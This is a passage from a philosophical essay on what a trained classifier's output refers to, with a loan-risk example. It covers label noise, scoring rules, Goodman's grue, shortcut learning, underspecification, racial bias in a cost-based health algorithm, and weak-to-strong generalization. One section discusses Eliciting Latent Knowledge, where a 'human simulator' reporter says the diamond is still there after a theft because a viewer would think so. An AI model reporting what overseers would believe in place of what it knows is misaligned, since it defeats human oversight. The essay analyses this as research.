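A coder who marks every bitcoin speculator "high risk" makes errors that the leave-one-out test can't detect. If one speculator's file is left out, a network trained on the others still gives that person a high score, so the degree of memorisation is close to zero. The network has learned the prejudice the same way it learned that heavy debts are risky. Early stopping doesn't help either, because the prejudice is one of the simple patterns that networks tend to learn first. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave 40% of the examples of each digit the label of the next digit, the network began predicting the next digit for part of each class within one epoch, whether or not the image was mislabelled.

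Brodley and Friedl warn that high accuracy on new files labelled by the same process may only mean that the classifier has fitted the labelling errors well. Comparing two classifiers trained on separate halves of the files has the same weakness, because both would learn to reject speculators.

A classifier can sometimes do better than its labels if it already has a good grasp of the subject. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They first trained a weak language model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find its best achievable performance. The share of the performance gap recovered is

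(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that matches a model trained on correct labels scores 1. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student scores 15/20, or 0.75.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a range of language tasks. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% in some settings by adding a loss term that favoured confident answers even when they contradicted the teacher. The students recovered much less when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. A likely explanation is that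 a strong model has already learned something close to the target property from other text, so even faulty labels are enough to pick it out. The bank's network starts with random parameters and sees only loan files, so it lacks this advantage.

The recovered share doesn't show which mistakes the student has avoided. Suppose a teacher is wrong about 20% of applicants. Half of these mistakes are random, and the other half are made because the applicants are speculators. A student that avoids the random mistakes but copies every mistake about speculators is right 90% of the time. If the best achievable accuracy is 100%, the student has recovered half of the gap while keeping all of the teacher's prejudice about speculators.

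Later work suggests when this is likely to happen. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that student models gain most from training when they and their teachers know different things, and less when they would have made the same mistakes anyway. They also found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which makes one model a less useful check on another.

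Burns and colleagues pointed out another difference between their experiments and training on people's labels. A strong language model has read a great deal of human writing, so it may find human errors easier to predict than a small model's errors. The student could then be as familiar with "what a coder who distrusts speculators would write" as with "likely to default". If the labels fit the first description better, training may well select it.

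## Scoring rules and simplicity as ways to choose between properties

How well a description fits the labels depends on how we measure fit, and engineers use several measures. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* that the choice of measure could affect what a classifier refers to. In their example, bitcoin speculators are hard to assess, so SmartCredit is often very confident about them and wrong. They suppose that if the engineers train it with the Brier score, its output might express "high risk". If the engineers use log loss instead, its output might express "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator", which applies to the same people as "high risk or speculator".

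### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared loss we have used so far, (s − y)², where s is the classifier's output and y is the label, written as 1 or 0. Log loss is −ln s when y = 1 and −ln(1 − s) when y = 0, where ln is the natural logarithm. Both scores are averaged over a set of files, and lower is better.

The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. If a high-risk applicant gets an output of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.980 and the log loss is 4.61. If the output is 0.001, the scores are 0.998 and 6.91. The more extreme mistake raises the Brier score by less than 2% but log loss by 50%. A Brier score can't exceed 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

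Cappelen and Dever make the same comparison but get 1.9602 and 1.996002 for the Brier score, and 2 and 3 for log loss. Their formula for the Brier score has one term per file, but their figures add a second term for the probability of "low risk", which doubles the score. They use base-10 logarithms, which divides log loss by about 2.3. Neither difference affects their argument, because multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which forecast minimises it (Waghmare and Ziegel 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

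### What unlimited data selects

Brier proposed his score in 1950 as one that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. A score is strictly proper if the true probability, and no other number, gives the best expected score. We have already seen that squared loss has this property. For log loss, suppose that the coders mark a share p of the applicants with a certain file "high risk". If the classifier gives them all the output s, its average loss is

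−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The slope of this curve is (s − p)/(s(1 − s)), which is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above it. The loss is therefore smallest when s equals p.

With unlimited files and a flexible enough function, both scores lead to the same classifier. If 40% of the speculators with a certain file are high risk and the coders label them all correctly, the classifier gives each of them 0.4, and the confident mistakes in Cappelen and Dever's example disappear. If the coders mark every speculator "high risk", it gives each of them 1. The difference between the two properties therefore comes from the labels, not the choice of score.

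Some other losses do change the best classifier. If the loss is the absolute difference between s and y, the best output for a group with p = 0.4 is 0. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, adds that a loss determines the best output only for inputs that can occur. Both the Brier score and log loss allow any output for a form that no applicant would ever submit.

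### When the scores disagree

The choice of score matters when the engineers can search only a limited family of functions that doesn't include the best one. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) likewise explains that any proper score leads to equally good forecasts, apart from sampling variation, if the model is correctly specified, but that this isn't guaranteed if the model is misspecified. Suppose the bank has ten correctly labelled files and must choose between two functions.

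| | Probability given to the correct label | Mean Brier score | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.6 on all ten files | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Function 2 | 0.99 on nine files, 0.001 on one | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Function 2 has the better Brier score because its worst mistake can add at most 1 to the total. The same mistake adds 6.91 to its log loss, so Function 1 has the better log loss.

Suppose the person function 2 gets wrong is low risk and is the only speculator among the ten. Function 2 gives this speculator a 0.999 chance of being high risk. With a cut-off of 0.5, its classifications of these ten people match "high risk or speculator", while function 1's match "high risk". Cappelen and Dever are right that the score can affect which property a classifier tracks, but here each score favours the property they pair with the other score. If the family also contained a function that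 assigned a probability of 0.99 to each of the ten correct labels, both scores would select it.

Log loss can pull a network towards a wrong label much harder than the Brier score does. The last step in a typical network converts a total, which can be any number, into a probability s. If y is 1 for a file labelled "high risk" and 0 otherwise, then as the total changes, log loss changes at the rate s − y and the Brier score at the rate 2(s − y)s(1 − s). Suppose that a partly trained network gives 0.01 to A, whom Pat wrongly marked "high risk". The rates have sizes 0.99 and about 0.02, so A's label pulls about 50 times as hard under log loss. For a file with an output of 0.5, the label pulls only twice as hard. If the engineers stop training early, a network trained with log loss is therefore more likely to have memorised A's label than one trained with the Brier score. Log loss keeps the classifier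 closer to labels that it would otherwise confidently contradict, which leads it towards "high risk" only if those labels are right.

The effect may be small in practice. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) reports a simulation, run 20 times with 1,500 training cases each, in which the pattern of true probabilities was too complicated for the fitted functions to reproduce. On new cases, functions trained with log loss had an average log loss of 0.493, compared with 0.500 for those trained with the Brier score. The Brier-trained functions had the lower mean squared error relative to the true probabilities, 0.0253 compared with 0.0264.

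*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains why the scores disagree, using a theorem that Schervish proved in 1989. By this theorem, nearly every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of the losses from wrong decisions at every cut-off. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally. Log loss weights a cut-off c in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, describe such scores as averages over the interests of different decision-makers who use the same forecast.

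If that is what a score represents, choosing a score means deciding which mistakes matter most, and the choice needn't change what the output is about. A hospital and a brewery may worry about different errors in a thermometer, but both want it to measure temperature. Cappelen and Dever would choose the score that gives readers more knowledge, and they suggest that log loss may suit a detector of guilt, where extreme errors are especially bad.

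### Scoring a property instead of a function

Their formula, however, anchors SmartCredit to the simplest property that reliably gets a low score when compared with the hand-coded facts. A property either applies to someone or doesn't, so we can treat it as an output of 1 or 0. In the speculator example the labels are correct, so "high risk" gets a perfect score on both measures. "High risk or speculator" is wrong about every low-risk speculator, so neither version of the formula, taken literally, selects it.

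Under the literal formula, the choice of score does matter when Pat makes three mistakes in 4,000 files. "High risk" then has a Brier score of 3/4,000, or 0.00075, but its log loss is infinite because it gives three labels a probability of 0. "High risk or one of A, B and C" has a perfect score on both measures. Even one mistake would be enough for the log-loss version to rule out "high risk". This is a good reason to reject that version as a theory of reference, since "gold" can still refer to gold when a few of the samples were something else.

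Cappelen and Dever might instead mean that we should compare the classifier's outputs with each candidate property. On this reading, their example can work. Replacing "high risk" with "high risk or speculator" changes the correct answer for low-risk speculators from 0 to 1. For a speculator with output s, this improves the Brier score by s² − (1 − s)², or 2s − 1, and improves log loss by ln(s/(1 − s)). Suppose one low-risk speculator gets 0.999 and five others get 0.3. The total Brier score gets worse by 1.0, while the total log loss improves by 2.7, so the Brier score favours "high risk" and log loss favours "high risk or speculator". If one gets 0.001 and the other five get 0.7, the results reverse. Which property each scoring rule favours therefore depends on the particular mistakes the classifier makes.

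Under the Brier version of the literal formula, "high risk" scores slightly worse than the disjunction that names A, B and C. If "high risk" is still the right answer, that must be because it is simpler.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman showed in 1954 why simplicity is hard to rely on. He introduced the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines as "either green and observed before t or blue and not observed before t", where t is a fixed time. If t is next New Year's Day, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We still expect the emeralds we find next year to be green, and it would be irrational to expect blue ones.

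Whether a property's definition contains an "or" depends on which words we start with, so the "or" in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "green" is simpler. Suppose "hisky" means "high risk and not a speculator, or a speculator and not high risk". Someone who learned "hisky" first would have to define "high risk" as "hisky and not a speculator, or a speculator and not hisky". The two definitions have the same form, so counting words can't show which property is simpler.

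The philosopher David Lewis raises the same problem for scientific theories in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). For any theory, however complicated, we can define a word "F" that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. We can then state the whole theory as "everything is F".

### Natural properties

Lewis's solution is that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whatever words people have. The perfectly natural ones are those of fundamental physics, such as having a certain charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is not perfectly natural, but it is more natural than grue.

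Lewis used this idea to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that if an interpretation of our words only has to make our theories true, countless bizarre interpretations qualify. Lewis proposed that a good interpretation must also assign eligible meanings, and that more natural properties are more eligible. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism. On this view, a word can still refer to grue, but only if something in the speaker's use of it favours grue over green.

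Lewis illustrates this with an example from Kripke. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 when any of the numbers is above some limit. If someone has only ever added small numbers, their answers fit quaddition as well as addition. Lewis says they still mean addition, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and addition wins by default.

"High risk or one of A, B and C" is also less eligible than "high risk" because it adds a disjunction, and it fits Pat's labels only very slightly better. Lewis's proposal therefore gives a plausible reason for choosing "high risk". Its implications are less clear for the coders who mark every speculator "high risk". If a tenth of the applicants are low-risk speculators, "high risk" disagrees with a tenth of the labels, and Lewis doesn't specify how much weight to give eligibility relative to fit.

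J. R. G. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, says he has no idea what a microphysical definition of ordinary things such as shoes or string would be, though he leaves open whether others could argue that such definitions exist. Defaulting on a loan, which involves contracts and money, looks at least as hard to define. *Natural Properties* reports Ted Sider's related worry that "green" and "grue" come out equally natural if both have only infinitely long definitions in physical terms.

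One of the three repairs Williams considers is to count the properties studied by sciences such as biology as perfectly natural too, but words for artefacts and much of everyday life would still need definitions. Another is to treat "more natural than" as basic and do without definitions. But Lewis needs to rank interpretations of a whole language. With three words to interpret, interpretation A might be more natural than B on two of them, B more natural than C on two, and C more natural than A on two, so that none is best overall. This is less of a problem for a loan classifier, which has only one output to interpret. But it isn't obvious that "likely to default" is more natural than "has moved more than three times in three years", and if it isn't, naturalness won't help the bank rule out the second property.

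The last repair is to measure the length of definitions in an ordinary language such as English. Williams points out that this seems arbitrary. It also gives wrong results. If French speakers applied "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", then under this theory "vert" would probably still mean green. English is a less arbitrary choice for a classifier whose readers all speak it, but the content of the output would then depend on who reads it.

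Others doubt that naturalness affects reference directly. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Brian Weatherson argues that for Lewis, naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe. Interpreting people charitably means attributing reasonable beliefs to them, and their beliefs help determine what their words mean. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed reference magnetism. If they are right, Lewis's theory doesn't apply directly to a loan classifier, which presumably has no beliefs to interpret. It does apply to Pat, whom we should interpret as meaning "high risk". The classifier's output could inherit Pat's meaning and so express the same property, but that is the coder's-intention reading, and naturalness wouldn't help someone who rejects that reading.

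A philosopher could still accept reference magnetism without attributing it to Lewis, but would need to explain why naturalness matters. *Natural Properties* describes how Shamik Dasgupta challenges the claim that knowledge about natural properties is especially valuable. He stipulates a rival feature, "graturalness", which grue has to a higher degree than green, and asks why naturalness should matter more. An answer that appeals to similarity, for example, faces the same question about a rival notion, "grimilarity". One can also ask why reference should follow naturalness rather than graturalness. *Natural Properties* replies that it is unclear whether any claim about what is valuable for its own sake could meet Dasgupta's standard. Lewis would probably say that eligibility is part of what it is to be a content, so there is no further fact to explain.

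### Simplicity for a network

Training might supply a standard of simplicity without any metaphysics. Freiesleben notes that when a network has more parameters than training cases, infinitely many functions fit the data perfectly. The network's design and initial parameters influence which of these functions training finds, and engineers call these influences inductive biases. If they favour functions that are simple for the network, perhaps the output expresses the property simplest by that standard.

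But what is simple for a network may not be simple for us. Suppose the bank's form has a box for bitcoin speculators to tick. A logistic regression that tracks "high risk" needs only a very large weight on that box to track "high risk or speculator" instead. If the bank replaced the box with a list of transactions, the same change might require many more parameters. The entries on the form play the role of Goodman's vocabulary, so redesigning the form can change which property is simpler. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people use and some that people don't, and he cites evidence that image classifiers rely on texture patterns that people ignore.

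One of Williams's arguments supports judging a network by its own standard of simplicity. He imagines speakers who live among things for which English has no words. They could surely refer to those things, but a theory that measured simplicity in English would probably misinterpret what they say. If we used our standard for a network, we might misinterpret it in the same way, especially if it can have the alien contents that Cappelen and Dever describe.

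However, a network's biases also help determine which function it learns. If the same biases determine what its output expresses, the output will tend to express whatever property the network tracks, and many apparent errors will count as correct. For example, if frequent moves are the simplest pattern that fits the labels well, the bridge engineer's 0.8 is correct. Lewis avoided this problem by insisting that naturalness doesn't depend on which properties a thinker's states involve.

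Judging each network by its own standard can also give different contents to classifiers that behave identically. Suppose the bank trains one classifier on forms with the box and another on forms with the list of transactions, and both give every applicant the same score. The simplest property that fits well might be "high risk or speculator" for one and "high risk" for the other. When both reject a low-risk speculator, the first classifier's verdict would then be true and the second's false. An altimeter and a barometer can differ in this way too, but their dials show which quantity each measures. The bank's staff would see the same number from both classifiers, and would have to study how each was built to find out what its score meant.

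## Proxies that agree with the target during training

The bank's classifier gave the bridge engineer a score of 0.8 because, in its training files, people who moved often were also likely to default. Frequent moves are a cue, a feature of the input that correlates with the target property. A proxy can also replace the label. A bank without a hand-coder might train on repayment records, using "defaulted" as the label instead of "high risk", although some risky borrowers get lucky and repay, and some safe ones lose their jobs and default. Where a hand-coder does write the labels, "would strike this coder as high risk" is also a property of each file, and it fits the labels at least as well as "high risk" does.

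To separate moving from risk, the bank needs files of safe people who move often. But more repayment records won't separate defaulting from being high risk, because each new label also records whether someone defaulted. Likewise, more labels from the same coder won't separate risk from the coder's opinion of it.

### Cues that networks prefer

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new cases from the same source as the training cases but fails on cases from elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned to tell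 them apart by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position or pixel count.

Real data contain shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had much higher rates than others.

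In the most famous example, which probably never happened, an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to detect the weather because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which disagree about the decade, the army and whether the tanks were photographed under clouds or in sun. None can be traced to a primary source. The story likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Laveen Kanal, who worked on detecting tanks in aerial photographs at the time, recalled that the method worked well enough for the army to keep the reports secret.

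Controlled experiments are better evidence. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so any one of these cues was enough to identify the three categories. In the test images, the cues no longer varied together. A network that follows only colour scores 100% on these images when they are labelled by colour, and 33.3% when they are labelled by any other cue.

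All three types of network tested scored close to 100% for colour. Two scored about 33% for everything else, while the third made some use of size, shape and orientation. The ranking of features barely changed over ten runs with different initial parameters. With colour left out, the networks relied on size. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, they relied most on ethnicity.

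These networks could have followed shape, and did when shape was the only cue that predicted the label. Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more parameter settings follow colour than shape, because colour takes less information to describe, so training is more likely to end at a setting that follows colour.

A network may even prefer an easy cue that is less accurate than the target. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. The object always matched the label, but in one training set the texture matched it only 75% of the time. On new images where texture and object conflicted, networks trained on this set followed the texture 75% of the time and the object only 9% of the time. Networks trained on images where the texture matched the label no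 more often than chance followed the texture 7% of the time and the object 31%. After one further pass through images in which the texture was a reliable guide to the label, these networks followed the object only 5% of the time.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) attributes such preferences both to how well a cue predicts the label and to the cue's availability, which is roughly how easily a network can extract it. In photographs of birds, the background influenced networks more than it would have influenced the best possible classifier. Similarly, a loan classifier might rely on how often an applicant has moved because that is a single number on the form, while the real signs of risk are spread over twenty entries.

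### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different functions that do equally well on new cases from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a conflict between the data and the target, as when surgeons draw ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A network trained on photographs that include these marks has to use the ink to do as well as possible on them, and it will then fail on photographs without ink. In an underspecified problem, some function that follows the target does as well as any other on the training distribution, but training may return a different one.

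Retraining a network with a new random seed, which changes things like its initial parameters, can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the data alone caused the faults, the new network should have the same ones. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained with different seeds had different faults, in applications that included medical imaging and predictions from health records.

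In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for instance, doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

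This looks quite different from Scimeca and colleagues' result, where nearly every run produced a classifier that relied on colour. Perhaps chance determines which cue a classifier uses only when no cue is much easier to learn than the others.

Two equally accurate predictors can also disagree on many individual cases, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) points out. If two loan classifiers are each wrong about 10% of applicants, they may disagree about up to 20%. Whether an applicant gets a loan could then depend on the random seed used in training. A hospital's choice between two products could also depend on the seed. If it compares only one trained copy of each design, any difference it finds may come from the seeds rather than the designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence such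 comparisons need.

Underspecification also counts against the view that each network's output means whatever that network tracks. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies had the same design, examples and labels. On this view, "follows" might mean something different in each copy, and the ordinary test scores wouldn't show it. If the labels or the coders' intentions determine what the output means, "follows" means the same thing in all 100, and some copies are much worse at detecting it.

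### Medical cost as a label for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care for people with complex health needs. The system used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict how much their care would cost in the next. Its inputs did not include race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

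The study covered 6,079 patients at one hospital who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's score with their costs and health in the following year. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

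This happened because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care was one likely reason. A simulation gave places above the threshold to sicker Black patients until the gap in health closed, which raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

There is a fairly good case that the system's number was about cost and was right on average, rather than a misjudgment of need. Each label recorded what the patient's care had in fact cost, so none was a mistake like Pat's. There was no hand-coder whose intention could settle what the number was about, but the developers intended to predict cost. The shared-property reading gives the same answer, because patients with high labels have high cost in common.

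The hospital, however, used the number to decide who needed extra care. If "qualifies automatically" means that a patient is among those with the greatest need, it was wrong about many people, even where the predicted cost was right. A patient who was passed over has the same complaint whether the error was in the prediction or in how the hospital used it, but the two errors need different repairs. Predicting cost more accurately would help if the prediction were wrong. Here it would have kept the gap or even widened it.

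Obermeyer and colleagues tested a different label by training two new classifiers on the same inputs, one to predict cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring patients under the cost classifier and 26.7% under the other. When the researchers worked with the system's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%. But the number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for health. A condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

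### What is so and what a person would conclude

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security cameras will show. To do this well, it may have to model what is happening in the room, including things the cameras miss. The owners want another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases that people labelled after watching the footage.

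Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor has inferred about the room. A human simulator answers with its prediction of what a person watching the footage would conclude. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the predictor has detected the theft and the reporter is asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

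Labels on which the two agree can't separate them. Let d(x) and h(x) be the answers of the direct translator and the human simulator in case x, and let y be the label. If people judge every training case correctly, then d(x) = h(x) = y throughout, so

L(d(x), y) = L(h(x), y)

for any loss L. The average losses are also equal, and a million more cases of the same kind would leave them equal. Probes for truth face the same problem if they learn only from statements whose truth people already know.

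Adding harder cases can make the problem worse. If people misjudge one case in a hundred, a perfect human simulator still matches every label, while a perfect direct translator contradicts 1% of them, so training would favour the human simulator. In the same way, Pat's mistakes favour "would strike Pat as high risk" over "high risk".

The owners might penalize complicated reporters, hoping that direct translation is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues reply that the predictor might represent the room in terms so unlike ours that translation takes more parameters than simulation. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure was enough for them to reject a proposal, but it doesn't show that the penalty would usually fail.

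On the coder's-intention reading, the reporter's "yes" means what the people who labelled the footage meant by it, which is that the diamond is there. The human simulator's "yes" after the theft is therefore false. This is surely the right description, but the owners can't use it to detect the theft, because they have seen the same footage and would also have answered "yes".

### Training classifiers to disagree

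When people can find out the truth about a few cases, engineers can look for the cases that matter most. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give one network several outputs, called heads, and train each head to fit the labelled cases. They also penalise mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled cases. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer helps to predict another's. It is zero when the answers are independent and high when two heads always agree or always disagree, so reversing another head's answers does not avoid the penalty.

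On the bank's files, one head might base its predictions on frequent moves and another on debts and income. The bank would then investigate a few applicants on whom the heads disagree, such as the engineer, and keep the head that turned out to be right. One applicant is enough to decide between two heads, and three are enough to decide among eight if each result rules out half of the remaining heads.

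Asking about cases where the candidates disagree is an older idea called "query-by-committee". *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) develops it by looking for the smallest change to an observed case that would make two causal models disagree. For the engineer, this might be the same form with three moves instead of four.

Running one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for training several models to disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. On one benchmark, each model wrote ten programs per task, and all ten behaved alike on between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks. In those cases, the programs all followed one interpretation, so comparing them would not reveal that the description allowed others.

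Training heads to disagree works only if the unlabelled cases separate the properties. If every frequent mover in the bank's unlabelled files is also deep in debt, the heads may split over something irrelevant, such as the applicant's postcode. A few conflicts may not be enough either. Suppose that 40% of the unlabelled applicants are high risk and move often, 40% are neither, 10% are only high risk, and 10% only move often. A head that follows risk and a head that follows moves would agree on 80% of the applicants, so their mutual information would be about 0.28 bits. The penalty would make them agree less often, even though they are the two heads the bank wants to compare.

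Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that these methods are very sensitive to the make-up of the unlabelled data. They also found that the results depend heavily on the network's design and pretraining, so disagreement alone is not enough. If most parameter settings classify by colour, the heads may learn different versions of colour without any of them learning shape.

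Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address the first problem in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, encourages the heads to disagree confidently on some unlabelled cases and lets them agree on the rest. It matched or beat earlier methods on benchmarks where a misleading cue agreed with the target in every training case.

All these methods assume that the target fits the labels. They would not have found medical need in the hospital's data, because a head that tracked need would have contradicted the recorded costs of many Black patients, and training would have pushed it back toward predicting cost. A coder who marks every speculator "high risk" creates the same problem. In both cases, someone has to replace the labels before it makes sense to ask which of the properties that fit them is the target.

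The last step also needs a person who can tell which head is right. This is realistic for the engineer, whose employer can confirm why she moves. In the vault, a person who relies on the footage would choose the human simulator. Daniels and colleagues got competitive results on a measurement tampering benchmark, where a system has to tell whether something happened or the sensors only make it look that way. But they could score the method because the benchmark includes the true answers, and the vault's owners have no such answers.

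### Properties that nobody recognises

A person may also be unable to choose between heads because one of them follows a property that people have no concept of. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that this could easily happen in science. He holds that networks don't have concepts but develop "functional concept proxies", which play the same causal roles as concepts in some tasks and not in others. (A proxy in this sense is part of a network, not a property that agrees with the target.)

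One of Boge's examples is a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off the units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from its pictures, so in this task the units did what a concept of a tree would do. But the network also had units that added greyish-violet smudges to its pictures of bedrooms. Boge takes this as a sign that it had learned which pixels go together but had not learned the concept of a bed, since someone with that concept would not connect beds with smudges.

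His evidence from physics is more relevant to unfamiliar properties. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's reconstructed mass no longer helped identify it. In one version of the experiment, this alone left the network doing no better than chance, although the mass was not one of its inputs. Iten and colleagues (2020) trained a network with three internal units to predict the motion of a pendulum. One unit came to vary with the damping and another with the spring constant, while the third stayed almost inactive.

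Boge points out that Iten and colleagues could identify these quantities because they already knew what to compare the units with. A less familiar system might offer no such comparison. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's slight movements. Hans's cue failed outside his usual surroundings, whereas Boge worries about a network that follows a property that is reliable everywhere but that no human can name. In a loan classifier, such a property would be a candidate for what Cappelen and Dever call alien content.

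One reply is that people can learn the missing concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. Freiesleben counts a concept as human as soon as one person uses it and can communicate about it, so by his definition, human concepts can come to include those first learned by a network. Boge accepts that the problem is contingent and that methods for interpreting networks may partly help, but doubts they will be enough when a network's success depends on many complex new concepts. Chess is also a favourable case, since its rules are fixed and the best players have studied it all their lives.

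In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) is more willing than Boge to credit networks with concepts, because he treats having a concept as a matter of abilities, not consciousness. But he warns that a set of examples doesn't settle which concept a network has. A network that seems to recognize airplanes may be responding to shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Similarly, the grandmasters' improvement shows that they learned something useful from AlphaZero's positions, but they might have learned a different property that agrees with AlphaZero's on the positions they saw.

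## Invented cases with no record to check the label against

If the bank doubts Pat's label for a real applicant, it can look up how the loan turned out, but an invented applicant never had a loan. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Pat invents applicants because the bank's lending history doesn't contain enough cases. Pat first decides whether an applicant defaulted, then writes a file to match and adds the label. Cappelen and Dever say there is "no independent fact of the matter" about whether such a person is high risk. If so, Pat's labels on these files could never be mistaken in the way that the labels on A, B and C were. Whether that is right depends on what would make a label on an invented file correct.

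### Belief and stipulation

Under the least demanding standard, "high risk" is correct if Pat believes that a person with this file would be high risk, so Pat can go wrong only through a slip, such as ticking the wrong box. Two coders who gave opposite labels to the same invented waiter would both be right. But coders might well argue about the waiter, and one might back down after seeing repayment figures, which would make little sense if each were only reporting an opinion.

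Another possible standard is what the author stipulates. Arthur Conan Doyle couldn't have been wrong that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, because his stories make it so. Likewise, if Pat writes that an invented judge defaulted on a loan, then in Pat's story he did. But a borrower can default without having been high risk. If the judge had large savings and no debts, he may have been risky or just unlucky, and Pat may not have decided which.

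David Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978) proposes two ways to fill such gaps. On the first analysis, a claim is true in a story if it holds in the possible worlds most like ours where someone tells the story as known fact. Doyle never says whether Holmes lives nearer to Paddington or Waterloo station, but the real Baker Street is nearer to Paddington, so Holmes lives nearer to Paddington. The second analysis replaces the worlds most like ours with those that fit the common beliefs of the community the story came from. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake killed someone by climbing down a rope. Real snakes of that species can't climb ropes, so Holmes is wrong on the first analysis, but he may be right on the second if Doyle's public didn't know this.

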